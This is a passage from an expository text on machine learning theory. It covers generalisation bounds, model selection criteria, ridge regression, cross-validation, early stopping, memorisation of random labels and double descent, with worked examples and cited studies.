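If h outputs +1 or −1 and matches a fraction a of the signs, the sum inside the brackets is 2a − 1. R is 0 for a class with a single function, which matches half of the signs on average, and 1 for a class that shatters the inputs, which can match all of them. For classes in between, R equals 1 minus twice the lowest training error the class can reach on random labels, averaged over many draws.

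The generalisation bound is then simple. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a true error of at most

training error + R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The proof uses an imaginary second sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did, and pairs each training example with one from that sample. Swapping a pair doesn't change the probabilities, because both examples came from the same source, but it flips the sign of the pair's contribution to the difference between the errors on the two samples. We can therefore decide each swap with a coin flip, and these flips give the random signs. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) adds that we can estimate R from the training inputs alone, though the bound is then slightly looser.

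For classes with a known growth function, R is at most √(2 ln G(n) / n). For the linear classifier with 20 inputs and 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.17, so the bound on the gap is about 0.19, half of what the 1971 formula gives. The least-squares fit to coin-flip labels had a training error of 48.2%, so R is at least 0.036 for that class and those inputs. The exact value is hard to compute because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes on arbitrary labels is computationally hard in general.

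For linear functions with weights of length at most B, we can calculate R almost exactly. The sum Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·s, where s = Σ σᵢxᵢ. The w that makes this largest points in the same direction as s and has length B, so the maximum is B times the length of s. We know from the margin argument that the average squared length of s is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, so if every input has length at most r,

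R ≤ (B/n) × r√n = Br/√n

With B = r = 1 and 10,000 examples, R is at most 0.01, for 20 inputs or for 20 million.

To turn this into a bound on the classification error, we have to bring the margin back, since these functions output real numbers and not labels. Count a training example as a mistake if its margin is below γ, even if its label is right. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true error of at most

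share of training examples with margin below γ + 2Br/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.5 on every training example guarantees a true error below about 0.05, while a margin of 0.1 guarantees only an error below about 0.21. We have to fix the margin γ before seeing the data, though trying several values loosens the bound only slightly. The bound is useful only if the data allow a wide margin, which depends on how the target divides the inputs, so we can't determine the relevant capacity from the model class alone.

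### What the bounds leave out

The VC bound is the same for every data source, but the second half of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's paper gives a condition that depends on the source. Training errors converge uniformly to true errors exactly when the average logarithm of the number of patterns that the class produces on n random examples, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. For example, a class that contains every possible function has infinite VC dimension. If the source only ever produces ten different inputs, however, the class can produce at most 1,024 patterns for any n, so the condition holds and the learner succeeds. The condition is more precise than the VC dimension but harder to use, because checking it requires knowing the source.

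The bounds also do not depend on the target. The linear classifier's 0.37 is the same whether a line separates the labels perfectly or the labels are coin flips. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs, but it replaces the real labels with random ones. All of these bounds limit only the gap, or the estimation error that follows from it. When the target is a circle, for example, lines in the ordinary inputs and lines in the squared inputs have the same guarantee, although only the second class contains the target.

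Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives a limited defence of simplicity. A class with a lower VC dimension gives a better guarantee of learning a function close to the best in that class, which is a reason to prefer simpler classes. But the best function in a simple class may be poor, and prior knowledge about the problem may favour a larger class. The argument also applies only to classes, so it doesn't show that the simpler-looking of two functions in the same class is more likely to be right. Bounds that penalise some functions less than others can express such a preference, however.

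The VC bound is also the same for every learner that uses the class, whereas bias and variance depend on the learner (Chan, 2020, *Bias and Variance*, lecture slides). A learner that returns the same line whatever the data has no gap on average, and one that searches all lines for the fewest mistakes has the largest possible gap, yet the bound is 0.37 for both. This generality is useful when we don't know how someone chose a classifier. It is a weakness when the method strongly favours some functions in a large class, because the bound also covers functions the method would never return.

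This problem is worst for large neural networks. Many have far more parameters than training examples and can fit random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to 1 and neither bound gives a useful guarantee. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that a guarantee of this kind for a deep network could require trillions of examples or more, on tasks where thousands are typically enough in practice.

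## How capacity is chosen from data

Modellers seldom know the slope and noise variance that the formula for the best number of bins requires, so they choose capacity from the sample. Training error alone can't determine the choice, because a model class that contains a smaller one always fits the training data at least as well. They therefore either add a penalty for capacity to the training error or measure the error on examples held out from fitting.

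### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned their bounds on the generalisation gap into a penalty in a 1974 book. They called the method structural risk minimisation, "risk" being another word for true error. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes the procedure:

1. Before seeing the data, arrange the functions in nested classes, each containing the one before, so that the VC dimension V rises from class to class.
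2. Find the function with the lowest training error in each class.
3. Add a penalty to each of these training errors, equal to the bound on the gap for that class.
4. Choose the function with the smallest sum.

Vapnik's penalty is a sharper version of the 1971 bound:

√((V (ln(2n/V) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Suppose we have 10,000 labelled points in the plane and the target is a slightly dented disc. The nested classes are polynomial boundaries of degree 1, 2 and 4, and δ is 0.05.

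| Boundary | VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Degree 2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Degree 4 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The smallest sum belongs to degree 2. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, state what the method guarantees. Suppose that in every class r the penalty g_r really is at least as large as the gap of every function in the class. Then

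true error of the chosen function ≤ smallest value over r of (lowest true error in class r + 2g_r)

The proof extends the one for a single class. The true error of the chosen function is at most its training error plus its penalty. That sum is no larger than the sum for any other class r, because we chose the smallest. In class r, the fitted function has a training error no higher than that of the class's best function, whose training error is in turn at most its true error plus g_r. If the best degree-2 boundary has a true error of 12%, the guarantee here is a true error of at most 0.12 + 2 × 0.08, or about 27%. (For all three penalties to hold at once with 95% confidence, we divide δ by three, which raises each penalty by 0.001 at most.)

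So the method does about as well as someone who knew in advance which class had the best bound, which is a weaker guarantee than finding the class with the lowest true error. With 10,000 examples and only 15 coefficients, the true errors in this example would probably be close to the training errors, so the degree-4 boundary would be better. Because loose bounds make the method underfit, the sums would favour that boundary only after the sample reached about 40,000.

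*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) reports that practitioners rarely use structural risk minimisation and often prefer validation, though it calls the idea a cornerstone of the theory. The idea of controlling capacity through nested classes has been more useful than the bound. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, define the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data. Vapnik lists three ways to nest the functions of a neural network: by the number of hidden units, by a limit on the length of the weight vector, and by how much the inputs are smoothed. On 2,007 test digits from the US Postal Service, a network trained only to minimise its training error had an error rate of 5.1%. A form of weight penalty reduced this to 4.1%, and smoothing the inputs reduced it to 3.95%. People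 misread about 2.5%. These gains are evidence for controlling capacity, but the 1991 paper doesn't show that the bound was used to choose the settings.

### Cp, AIC and BIC

For linear regression we can calculate the average gap exactly, so the penalty doesn't have to cover the worst case. Carnegie Mellon's *Model Selection* (2015), a set of lecture notes, compares the training output yᵢ with a fresh output yᵢ′ measured at the same input. The two have the same mean and variance. The fitted value ŷᵢ is the same in both comparisons, but it depends on yᵢ and not on yᵢ′. When we expand the expected squares of yᵢ − ŷᵢ and yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ, every term matches except the covariance, which lowers the training error by 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ). Averaging over the examples gives

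expected error with fresh noise = expected training error + (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

In least squares, each ŷᵢ is a weighted sum of all the training outputs. If Hᵢᵢ is the weight on the example's own output, the covariance is σ²Hᵢᵢ, and these weights add up to p. The gap is therefore 2σ²p/n. We found the same gap earlier for a target inside the model's class, but this argument works for any target, because the bias is the same on both sides. The statistic that Colin Mallows proposed adds the gap back:

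Cp = training error + 2σ²p/n

For the three polynomials fitted to ten points, with σ² = 0.04, the expected values of Cp are 0.18 for the line, 0.05 for the quadratic and 0.08 for degree 9. The quadratic has the lowest value and is therefore selected, but Cp wrongly ranks degree 9 ahead of the line because it doesn't measure errors between the training points. In practice σ² is unknown and is usually estimated from the residuals of the largest model. That would fail here because the degree-9 polynomial passes through all ten points, so its residuals are all zero.

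Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion, AIC, extends the idea to any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes. It estimates how much probability the fitted model will give to new data. For least squares with normally distributed noise, choosing by AIC means minimising

n ln(training error) + 2p

When the models' training errors differ only slightly and are close to σ², the Akaike information criterion (AIC) ranks them in the same way as Cp. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2p with p ln n, which is heavier once n is 8 or more.

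*Non-linear Modeling*, a lab exercise from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the squared errors for polynomials that predict wage from age in 3,000 workers. The degree-5 residuals give a σ² of 1,593, so each coefficient adds 2 × 1,593/3,000 = 1.06 to the Cp penalty. The AIC and BIC columns give each model's difference from the lowest value.

| Degree | p | Training error | Cp | AIC | BIC |
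|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,674.1 | 1,676.2 | 148 | 134 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,597.8 | 1,601.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,592.6 | 1,596.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,590.5 | 1,595.8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,590.1 | 1,596.5 | 1.2 | 11.4 |

Training error alone would select degree 5, Cp and AIC degree 4, and BIC degree 3. The choice between degrees 3 and 4 hardly matters for prediction, since their Cp values differ by less than 0.1%. Moving from a line to a quadratic matters far more, and it improves every criterion.

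The disagreement reflects different aims. Suppose the true model is on the list and we consider adding one useless coefficient to it. Fitting the coefficient lowers the total squared error by a random amount that averages σ². To be kept under Cp, it has to lower the total by more than 2σ², which happens by chance about 16% of the time, however large the sample. Under BIC with 3,000 examples, it has to lower the total by more than 8σ², which happens about 0.5% of the time, and that probability falls towards zero as n grows. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, with enough data BIC tends to find the true model if it is on the list, while Cp and AIC tend to choose a larger one, but the models BIC selects tend to predict less well. Someone who wants predictions, and doubts that any model on the list is exactly true, has good reason to use Cp or AIC.

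All three penalties assume that we chose the candidate inputs before looking at the outputs. Adding the best-fitting of 100 irrelevant inputs lowers the total squared error by almost 8σ² on average. Cp will then almost always favour including this useless input, and BIC will in more than a third of samples, because their penalties count the fitted coefficients but not the search.

### Ridge regression and the effective number of parameters

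Instead of removing coefficients, ridge regression keeps them all and penalises their size. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty and the constant term usually goes unpenalised. As Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes, this gives the same solutions as least squares with a limit on the length of w, so ridge regression also defines a set of nested classes. Neural network researchers call the same penalty weight decay.

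We can see its effect by looking at the inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, the principal directions of the data. For each direction there is a singular value s, where s² is the sum of the squared coordinates of the training inputs along it. The value is large if the inputs are spread widely in that direction. Each direction accounts for one component of the fitted outputs. Ridge regression takes the component that least squares would produce and multiplies it by

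s² / (s² + λ)

The factor is close to 1 where the inputs are spread widely compared with λ, and close to 0 where they hardly vary.

The covariance formula shows how to turn these factors into a parameter count. In least squares the covariances add up to σ²p. Carnegie Mellon's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) defines the effective number of parameters of any fitting method as the sum of the covariances divided by σ². A model that always predicts the average output has one effective parameter, and a model that copies every training output has n. For nearest neighbours it gives the n/k we found earlier, because each output has a weight of 1/k in its own prediction. For ridge regression it is the sum of the shrinkage factors:

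effective number of parameters = Σ s² / (s² + λ)

Suppose a model has 50 inputs and at least 50 training examples. The inputs vary a lot along three directions, with s² = 1,000, and little along the other 47, with s² = 1.

| λ | From the 3 wide directions | From the 47 narrow directions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
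| 100 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

With λ = 100 the model still has 50 non-zero coefficients, but the average gap between its training error and its error on fresh outputs is about that of a three-parameter regression. We can replace p in Cp with this effective number of parameters and compare values of λ as we would polynomial degrees. The effective number applies to fresh outputs at the training inputs; *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) develops a version for new inputs.

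Shrinking adds bias, but it can lower the total error when the signal is weak. Suppose the target's component along one direction has a squared length of σ²/4. Least squares keeps all the noise in that direction, so its expected error there is σ². Dropping the direction reduces the error to σ²/4, and multiplying the fitted component by 0.2 reduces it to 0.2σ². Ridge regression therefore works well when the directions in which the inputs hardly vary also contribute little to the target. If the output depends mainly on one of those directions, the penalty removes the part of the fit that is most useful for prediction.

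Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, where they predicted monthly stock market returns from 15 variables expanded into 12,000 random features. They chose the penalty again each month, using only earlier data. The median effective number of parameters, including the constant, was 2.49 when the model had 12 months of training data, 20.91 with 60 months and 40.84 with 120. Even without a penalty, a linear fit to 12 outputs has at most 12 effective parameters, so 2.49 should be compared with 12 rather than 12,000. With 12 months of data, the procedure chose the largest penalty available in about 48% of months, which reduced the forecast to the average of recent returns. None of the 12,000-feature models predicted better than that average.

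### Validation sets and cross-validation

A more direct method is to hold back some examples as a validation set, fit every candidate on the rest, and choose the one with the lowest validation error. This needs no formula for the gap and no estimate of σ², and it works for any loss and any kind of model, but it leaves fewer examples for fitting.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. In k-fold cross-validation, we divide the examples at random into k equal parts. For each part in turn, we fit the candidates on the other k − 1 parts and measure their errors on the part left out. We then average each candidate's k errors, choose the candidate with the lowest average, and usually refit it on all the data. Common values of k are 5 and 10.

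Every fit in cross-validation uses less than the full sample, which favours slightly smaller models. The best number of bins grows like n^(1/3), where n is the sample size. With five folds, each fit uses 80% of the data, so the best number of bins is about 7% lower than for the full sample. If we hold out half the data once, it is about 21% lower.

Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by setting k = n, and for least squares and ridge regression it takes only one fit. Hastie's derivation starts from the fit without example i. If we add the example back with its output replaced by that fit's own prediction, nothing changes, because the added point already agrees with the fit. Restoring the true output then moves the prediction by Hᵢᵢ times the difference between the two. So

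leave-one-out error of example i = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ)

When the weights Hᵢᵢ are small, squaring and averaging these errors gives nearly the same result as Cp. The Carnegie Mellon notes on model selection therefore treat Cp and AIC as fast approximations to leave-one-out. The notes also explain that people often use five or ten folds instead because the n training sets in leave-one-out are almost identical, so averaging over them does little to reduce the variance of the estimate.

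### Overfitting to the validation set

Choosing the best of N candidates on a validation set is a form of fitting, with a class of N functions. Suppose we test 100 classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 validation examples. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest would overstate true accuracy by about 3.2 points on average, or about 4.9 points with 10,000 classifiers. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. The finite-class bound for 100 classifiers, which holds however similar they are, is 6.4 points at 95% confidence.

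Saved versions of the same model also count as candidates. *GeNeX* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce validation overfitting, multiplies the number of training runs by the number of times each run checks the validation set. It finds that the inflation in the validation score grows at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of that product. The finite-class calculation also assumes that we fixed the candidates beforehand. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that if each new candidate depends on earlier scores, the held-out examples are no longer independent of the models. The usual safeguard is a separate test set that is not used to make any choice.

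An inflated score is harmless if we still pick a good model. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) re-analysed seven collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test errors. Hyperparameters are settings, such as λ or the number of layers, that the modeller fixes before fitting. The study checked how often the final setting had a higher test error than a setting that had the best validation error earlier in the same run. Excluding runs in which tuning had barely helped, there was no such loss in about 60%. In about 10%, the loss was severe, and the final setting had a higher test error than the first one tried. The results varied a lot between collections, with almost no losses in one and losses in more than half the runs in two others.

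Tuning on the test set has milder effects than its reputation suggests, at least in a small search. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each architecture, they drew 30 random data splits, trained models with 30 random settings on each split, and chose one of those 30 models by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy on every benchmark, but by little compared with the variation from other sources, such as the choice of data split. Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed the ranking, though a test-tuned model still has an unfair advantage over a validation-tuned one. Trying 30 random settings is also a weaker test of the problem than years of work on the same benchmark, or than AI agents that adjust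 each attempt based on the last score.

### Early stopping

Many models, including neural networks, learn by small repeated adjustments, and the number of adjustments also limits their capacity. In early stopping, we check the validation error regularly during training and keep the version of the model with the lowest error.

Linear regression shows why early stopping works. Gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Along a principal direction with singular value s, each step removes a fraction ηs² of the remaining distance to the least-squares fit, where η is the step size. After t steps, the fitted component is 1 − (1 − ηs²)^t times the least-squares one. This factor plays the same role as s²/(s² + λ) in ridge regression.

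With the same 50 inputs as before and a step size of 0.0005, each step covers half the remaining distance in the three wide directions but only 0.05% of it in the other 47. The effective number of parameters is 3.2 after 10 steps, 21.5 after 1,000 and 49.7 after 10,000. Stopping after 10 steps therefore has about the same effect as a ridge penalty of λ = 100.

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested early stopping at a time when many people expected networks with too many parameters to predict badly. Their seven problems were pronouncing English text, computing the parity of 7 and of 12 bits, controlling a robot arm, modelling two sets of sonar readings from a robot, and steering a car from camera images. They kept the training sets to between 100 and 1,000 examples so that overfitting was possible. The networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, or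 roughly 500 to 100,000 parameters.

The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, the two sonar tasks and the driving task, and the difference was so small that it took many repeated trials to confirm. Using a network that was slightly too small hurt performance more than using one that was far too large. On some tasks, small networks also got considerably worse when trained too long, so limiting network size did not remove the need to stop training early.

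To find out why, Caruana and colleagues trained an 800-unit network on the pronunciation task and compared its predictions after every pass through the data with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions came closest to those of the best 10-unit network first, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. At their closest, the large network's predictions were a squared distance of about 200 to 400 from those of the smaller networks, while the networks' squared error on the true outputs was about 1,600. The networks start with small weights, and large weights take many updates to develop, so the large network learns simpler functions before complicated ones.

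This was good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting in networks trained this way, but the result may not hold for other training methods. When the researchers used conjugate gradient, a faster method that reached a lower training error, the networks overfitted much more. The pronunciation comparison also used a large test set to find the best stopping point for the smaller networks. Someone with only a few hundred examples would have to find it from noisier validation scores.

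### Reading training and validation error

Modellers often diagnose a model by comparing its training and validation errors. If both are high, the model is probably underfitting, and more capacity or longer training should help. If the training error is low and the validation error is much higher, the model may be overfitting, and a stronger penalty, earlier stopping or more data should help. If both are close to the noise variance σ², no change to the model will help much.

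σ² is unknown, and the bin models show how this leads to ambiguous readings. Every row below uses 36 evenly spaced training examples.

| Target and noise | Bins | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 6, σ² = 1 | 1 | 3.97 | 4.03 |
| Flat, σ² = 4 | 1 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| Slope 6, σ² = 1 | 6 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Slope 6, σ² = 1 | 36 | 0 | 2.00 |

The model in the top row underfits badly, while the one below it is already as good as possible, but their errors are almost the same. We can tell them apart by trying a larger model. With six bins, the validation error falls to 1.25 for the sloped target and rises to 4.67 for the flat one. Repeated measurements at the same input also give an estimate of σ². For tasks that people do well, human performance is a rough substitute. The digit network's 5.1% error rate, against 2.5% for people, suggested that about half of its mistakes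 were avoidable.

The gap between the errors can also be misleading, as it was for the quadratic fitted to four points. Here the six-bin model has the lowest validation error but a gap of 0.34, compared with 0.06 for the one-bin model, which underfits. The gap may also come from a difference between the data sets. Fregonara and colleagues cite researchers who collected new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other, but most of the drop came from changes in the data, and the models kept nearly the same ranking.

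A model can also overfit in one region and underfit in another, which an average error doesn't show. Caruana and colleagues generated 20 points from a curve that was smooth on the left and wiggly on the right, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree. Degree 6 fitted the left side well but underfitted the right, while degree 10 fitted the right side better but overfitted the left. No degree worked for both sides, and a single validation score for each degree would only have identified the best compromise.

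A training error of zero is especially hard to interpret. The 36-bin model has one and predicts badly, with a validation error well above the lowest. But Bartlett and colleagues use "overfitting" only to mean fitting the data more closely than one should expect to, and they argue that experience with deep learning shows that such a fit need not lead to poor predictions.

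## Models that fit their training data exactly and still predict well

Mostly between 2016 and 2019, deep learning researchers trained image classifiers until they made no mistakes on the training data, and found that they still classified most new images correctly. One-nearest-neighbour models had always had zero training error, but it was surprising that some of the best available models did too, with far more parameters than examples, and that making them larger usually helped.

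### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on standard image collections, then retrained them from scratch with the same architecture and training settings after replacing every label with a random one. Random labels have no connection to the images, so there is nothing to learn from them. The table shows results without explicit regularisation on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. Guessing gets 10% of new images right.

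| Network | Parameters | New images right after real labels | Random training labels fitted | New images right after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

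All four networks also fitted the real labels perfectly. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks always fitted the training set exactly, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90% when every label was random. So a network that has memorised many wrong labels can still predict from the right ones, though the wrong ones make it less accurate.

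It takes surprisingly few parameters to fit anything at all. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can produce any outputs whatever on n different inputs. We can build one in three steps:

1. Choose d weights that turn each input into a single number, so that no two examples get the same number, and sort the examples by it.
2. Give the network one hidden unit per example. Each unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Place the threshold of unit j between the numbers of examples j − 1 and j.
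3. Example 1 now activates only unit 1, example 2 activates units 1 and 2, and so on. Set the output weight of unit 1 to get example 1 right, then the weight of unit 2 to get example 2 right, which leaves example 1 alone, and continue to the end.

For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels this takes about 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth of any network in the table.

The small Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points on real labels and 90 points on random ones. A bound on this gap that depends only on the hypothesis class, the inputs and the training method is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points and can't explain why the gap on real labels is only 14. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity, which is close to 1 for such networks, and on uniform stability, which measures how much a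 learned function can change when we replace one training example.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it is not enough to say that training confines a large network to a small, simple part of its class. If the networks could reach only a simple class of functions, the gap between training error and true error would be small even for random labels. Nobody can predict random labels, so the true error would be high, and the training error would have to be high too. But the training error was almost zero.

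Explicit regularisation helps these models predict well, but it doesn't explain most of their performance either. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. Inception and the plain networks still fitted random labels with the weight penalty on. AlexNet did not, so a penalty can sometimes prevent memorisation.

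The experiment shows only that what a network could fit is a poor guide to what it will learn from real data. It doesn't rule out a generalisation bound that depends on the particular function training finds, because the function that fits real labels may differ in kind from the one that fits random labels. CIFAR-10's original labels are also fairly clean, so fitting them exactly involves memorising little noise.

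### Bias and variance in wide networks

We can't tell from a low test error whether variance rose while bias fell faster, or whether there was no tradeoff. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured bias and variance directly in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They knew of no published measurements of the two on neural networks since those of Geman and colleagues in 1992.

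They varied the width of networks with one hidden layer. For each width they made 50 training sets by sampling with replacement from the original, trained a network on each, and estimated bias and variance much as Geman and colleagues had. They used no weight penalty and kept training long after the networks had fitted every example. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider. The same happened with a training set of only 100 digits, and with 80 noisy points from a sine curve. In the sine task they plotted 100 learned curves for each width, and the curves from networks with 10,000 hidden units were more alike than those from networks with 15.

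The variance of the networks' predictions has two parts. The variance due to optimisation is how much predictions scatter when the training set is fixed and only the random starting weights and the order of the examples change, averaged over training sets. The variance due to sampling is what would remain if we averaged infinitely many networks on each training set. In an experiment with 100 networks per width, the sampling variance rose slowly with width and levelled off, while the optimisation variance shrank enough to reduce the total. The classical intuition that variance grows with width is therefore partly right about sampling, but the growth is far smaller than the parameter count would suggest.

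The evidence has weaknesses. The training sets overlap, as they did in the 1992 digit experiment, so the estimate of variance from sampling is probably too low. With 100 digits, the step size had to be tuned separately for each width. With one step size for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily. Variance also changed differently with depth than with width.

In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal re-examined the 1992 plots by Geman and colleagues. Variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of widths in the digit experiment, and from 7 to 15 hidden units in the noise-free sine task. Neal and colleagues trained well past an exact fit and still saw variance fall as width increased, so incomplete training, which Geman and colleagues blamed, is a poor explanation for the decrease. Neal accepts that the tradeoff is real for nearest neighbours, smoothing splines and single decision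 trees, and asks only that textbooks stop presenting it as universal.

### Double descent

Error may rise with capacity in some experiments and fall in others because the experiments cover different parts of the same curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues proposed this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and called the curve double descent. As the number of parameters grows, the true error first falls and then rises, as in the classical U shape. It peaks around the interpolation threshold and then falls again, often below its first minimum.

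Their clearest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The model computes N random features of each image, each one a wave of random direction and frequency across the pixel values, and fits one weight per feature by least squares. Up to N = 10,000 the solution is unique. Beyond that, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the researchers chose the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Error on new digits followed the U shape until N approached 10,000, where the model could not classify them. With more features, the error fell below that of the best small model, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

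All the models beyond the threshold have zero training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues propose an explanation based on the size of the weights. Giving a new feature a weight of zero preserves any exact fit, so adding features can never increase the length of the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly. In these models, smaller weights are associated with smoother functions. They illustrated this by fitting ten data points in one dimension with 40 features and then with 4,000. The rescaled length of the weight vector fell from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother. Smoothness helps when the target is smooth, as it seems to be for digits, but it isn't guaranteed to help with other targets.

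Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for networks with one hidden layer. The networks had ten outputs and 4,000 training images, so an exact fit should need about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, and the peak in test error appeared near that size. By the same calculation, ImageNet would need about a billion parameters, more than most networks of the time had, and they concluded that the classical U shape still applied to data sets of that size. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the random-label experiment, in which a network with tens of millions of parameters learned 95% of a million random ImageNet labels. Getting the top label right is easier than matching all 1,000 output values exactly, so multiplying examples by outputs can greatly overstate the number of parameters needed to fit the labels.

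The peak was known before it was called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces related findings through papers from 1989 to 2000, many by physicists and pattern recognition researchers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates double descent to about three decades before 2019 and shows it in both a linear model and a deep network.

In 2019 Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They replaced the parameter count with the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost exactly, and predicted a peak in test error where this number is close to the number of training examples. Since longer training lets a network fit more examples, a peak can appear during training as well as across model sizes. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024)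 shows both kinds in ResNet-18 networks, a common convolutional design, trained for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the peak was most prominent with such added noise and weaker with early stopping.

### A case with exact formulas

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose each example has p independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The excess error on new inputs is then the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

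For p below n − 1, ordinary least squares has no bias, and its expected excess error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

With few parameters, this is close to the σ²p/n we found for new outputs at the training inputs, but it becomes far larger as p approaches n. With n = 100 and p = 90, the error is 0.9σ² at the training inputs and 10σ² at new inputs.

For p above n + 1, we take the minimum-norm solution. The part of its error that comes from noise is

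σ²n / (p − n − 1)

The formula is the earlier one with n and p swapped. A single training example shows why more features help. If its output contains an error ε, the smallest weights that reproduce ε spread it across all p features in proportion to their input values. The squared length of the weight vector is ε² divided by the squared length of the input vector, or about ε²/p. With more features, each weight absorbs less of the noise, and the resulting errors on a new example largely cancel.

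When the number of features p is close to the number of training examples n, there is little or no choice among the weights that fit the data exactly. The training inputs also hardly vary in some direction, so matching noise in the outputs can require very large weights. For 100 examples with 100 standard normal features, the smallest singular value of the input matrix is usually below 0.1, so noise of size 1 in that direction adds a weight component larger than 10. With 1,000 features and the same 100 examples, the smallest singular value is about 22, and the same noise adds a component of at most about 0.05.

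Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) calculated the error of linear models of this kind in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) covers the limit in which n and p grow in a fixed ratio.

Noise causes only part of the error. The minimum-norm weights are a combination of the n training inputs, so they can capture only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the n-dimensional space those inputs span. For independent features, this space is a random n-dimensional subspace of the p dimensions, so it captures on average n/p of the vector's squared length, and the fit loses the remaining 1 − n/p. The table uses n = 100, σ² = 1 and true weights with a squared length of 4. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 4.

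| Features p | Error from noise | Lost signal | Total | Total with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

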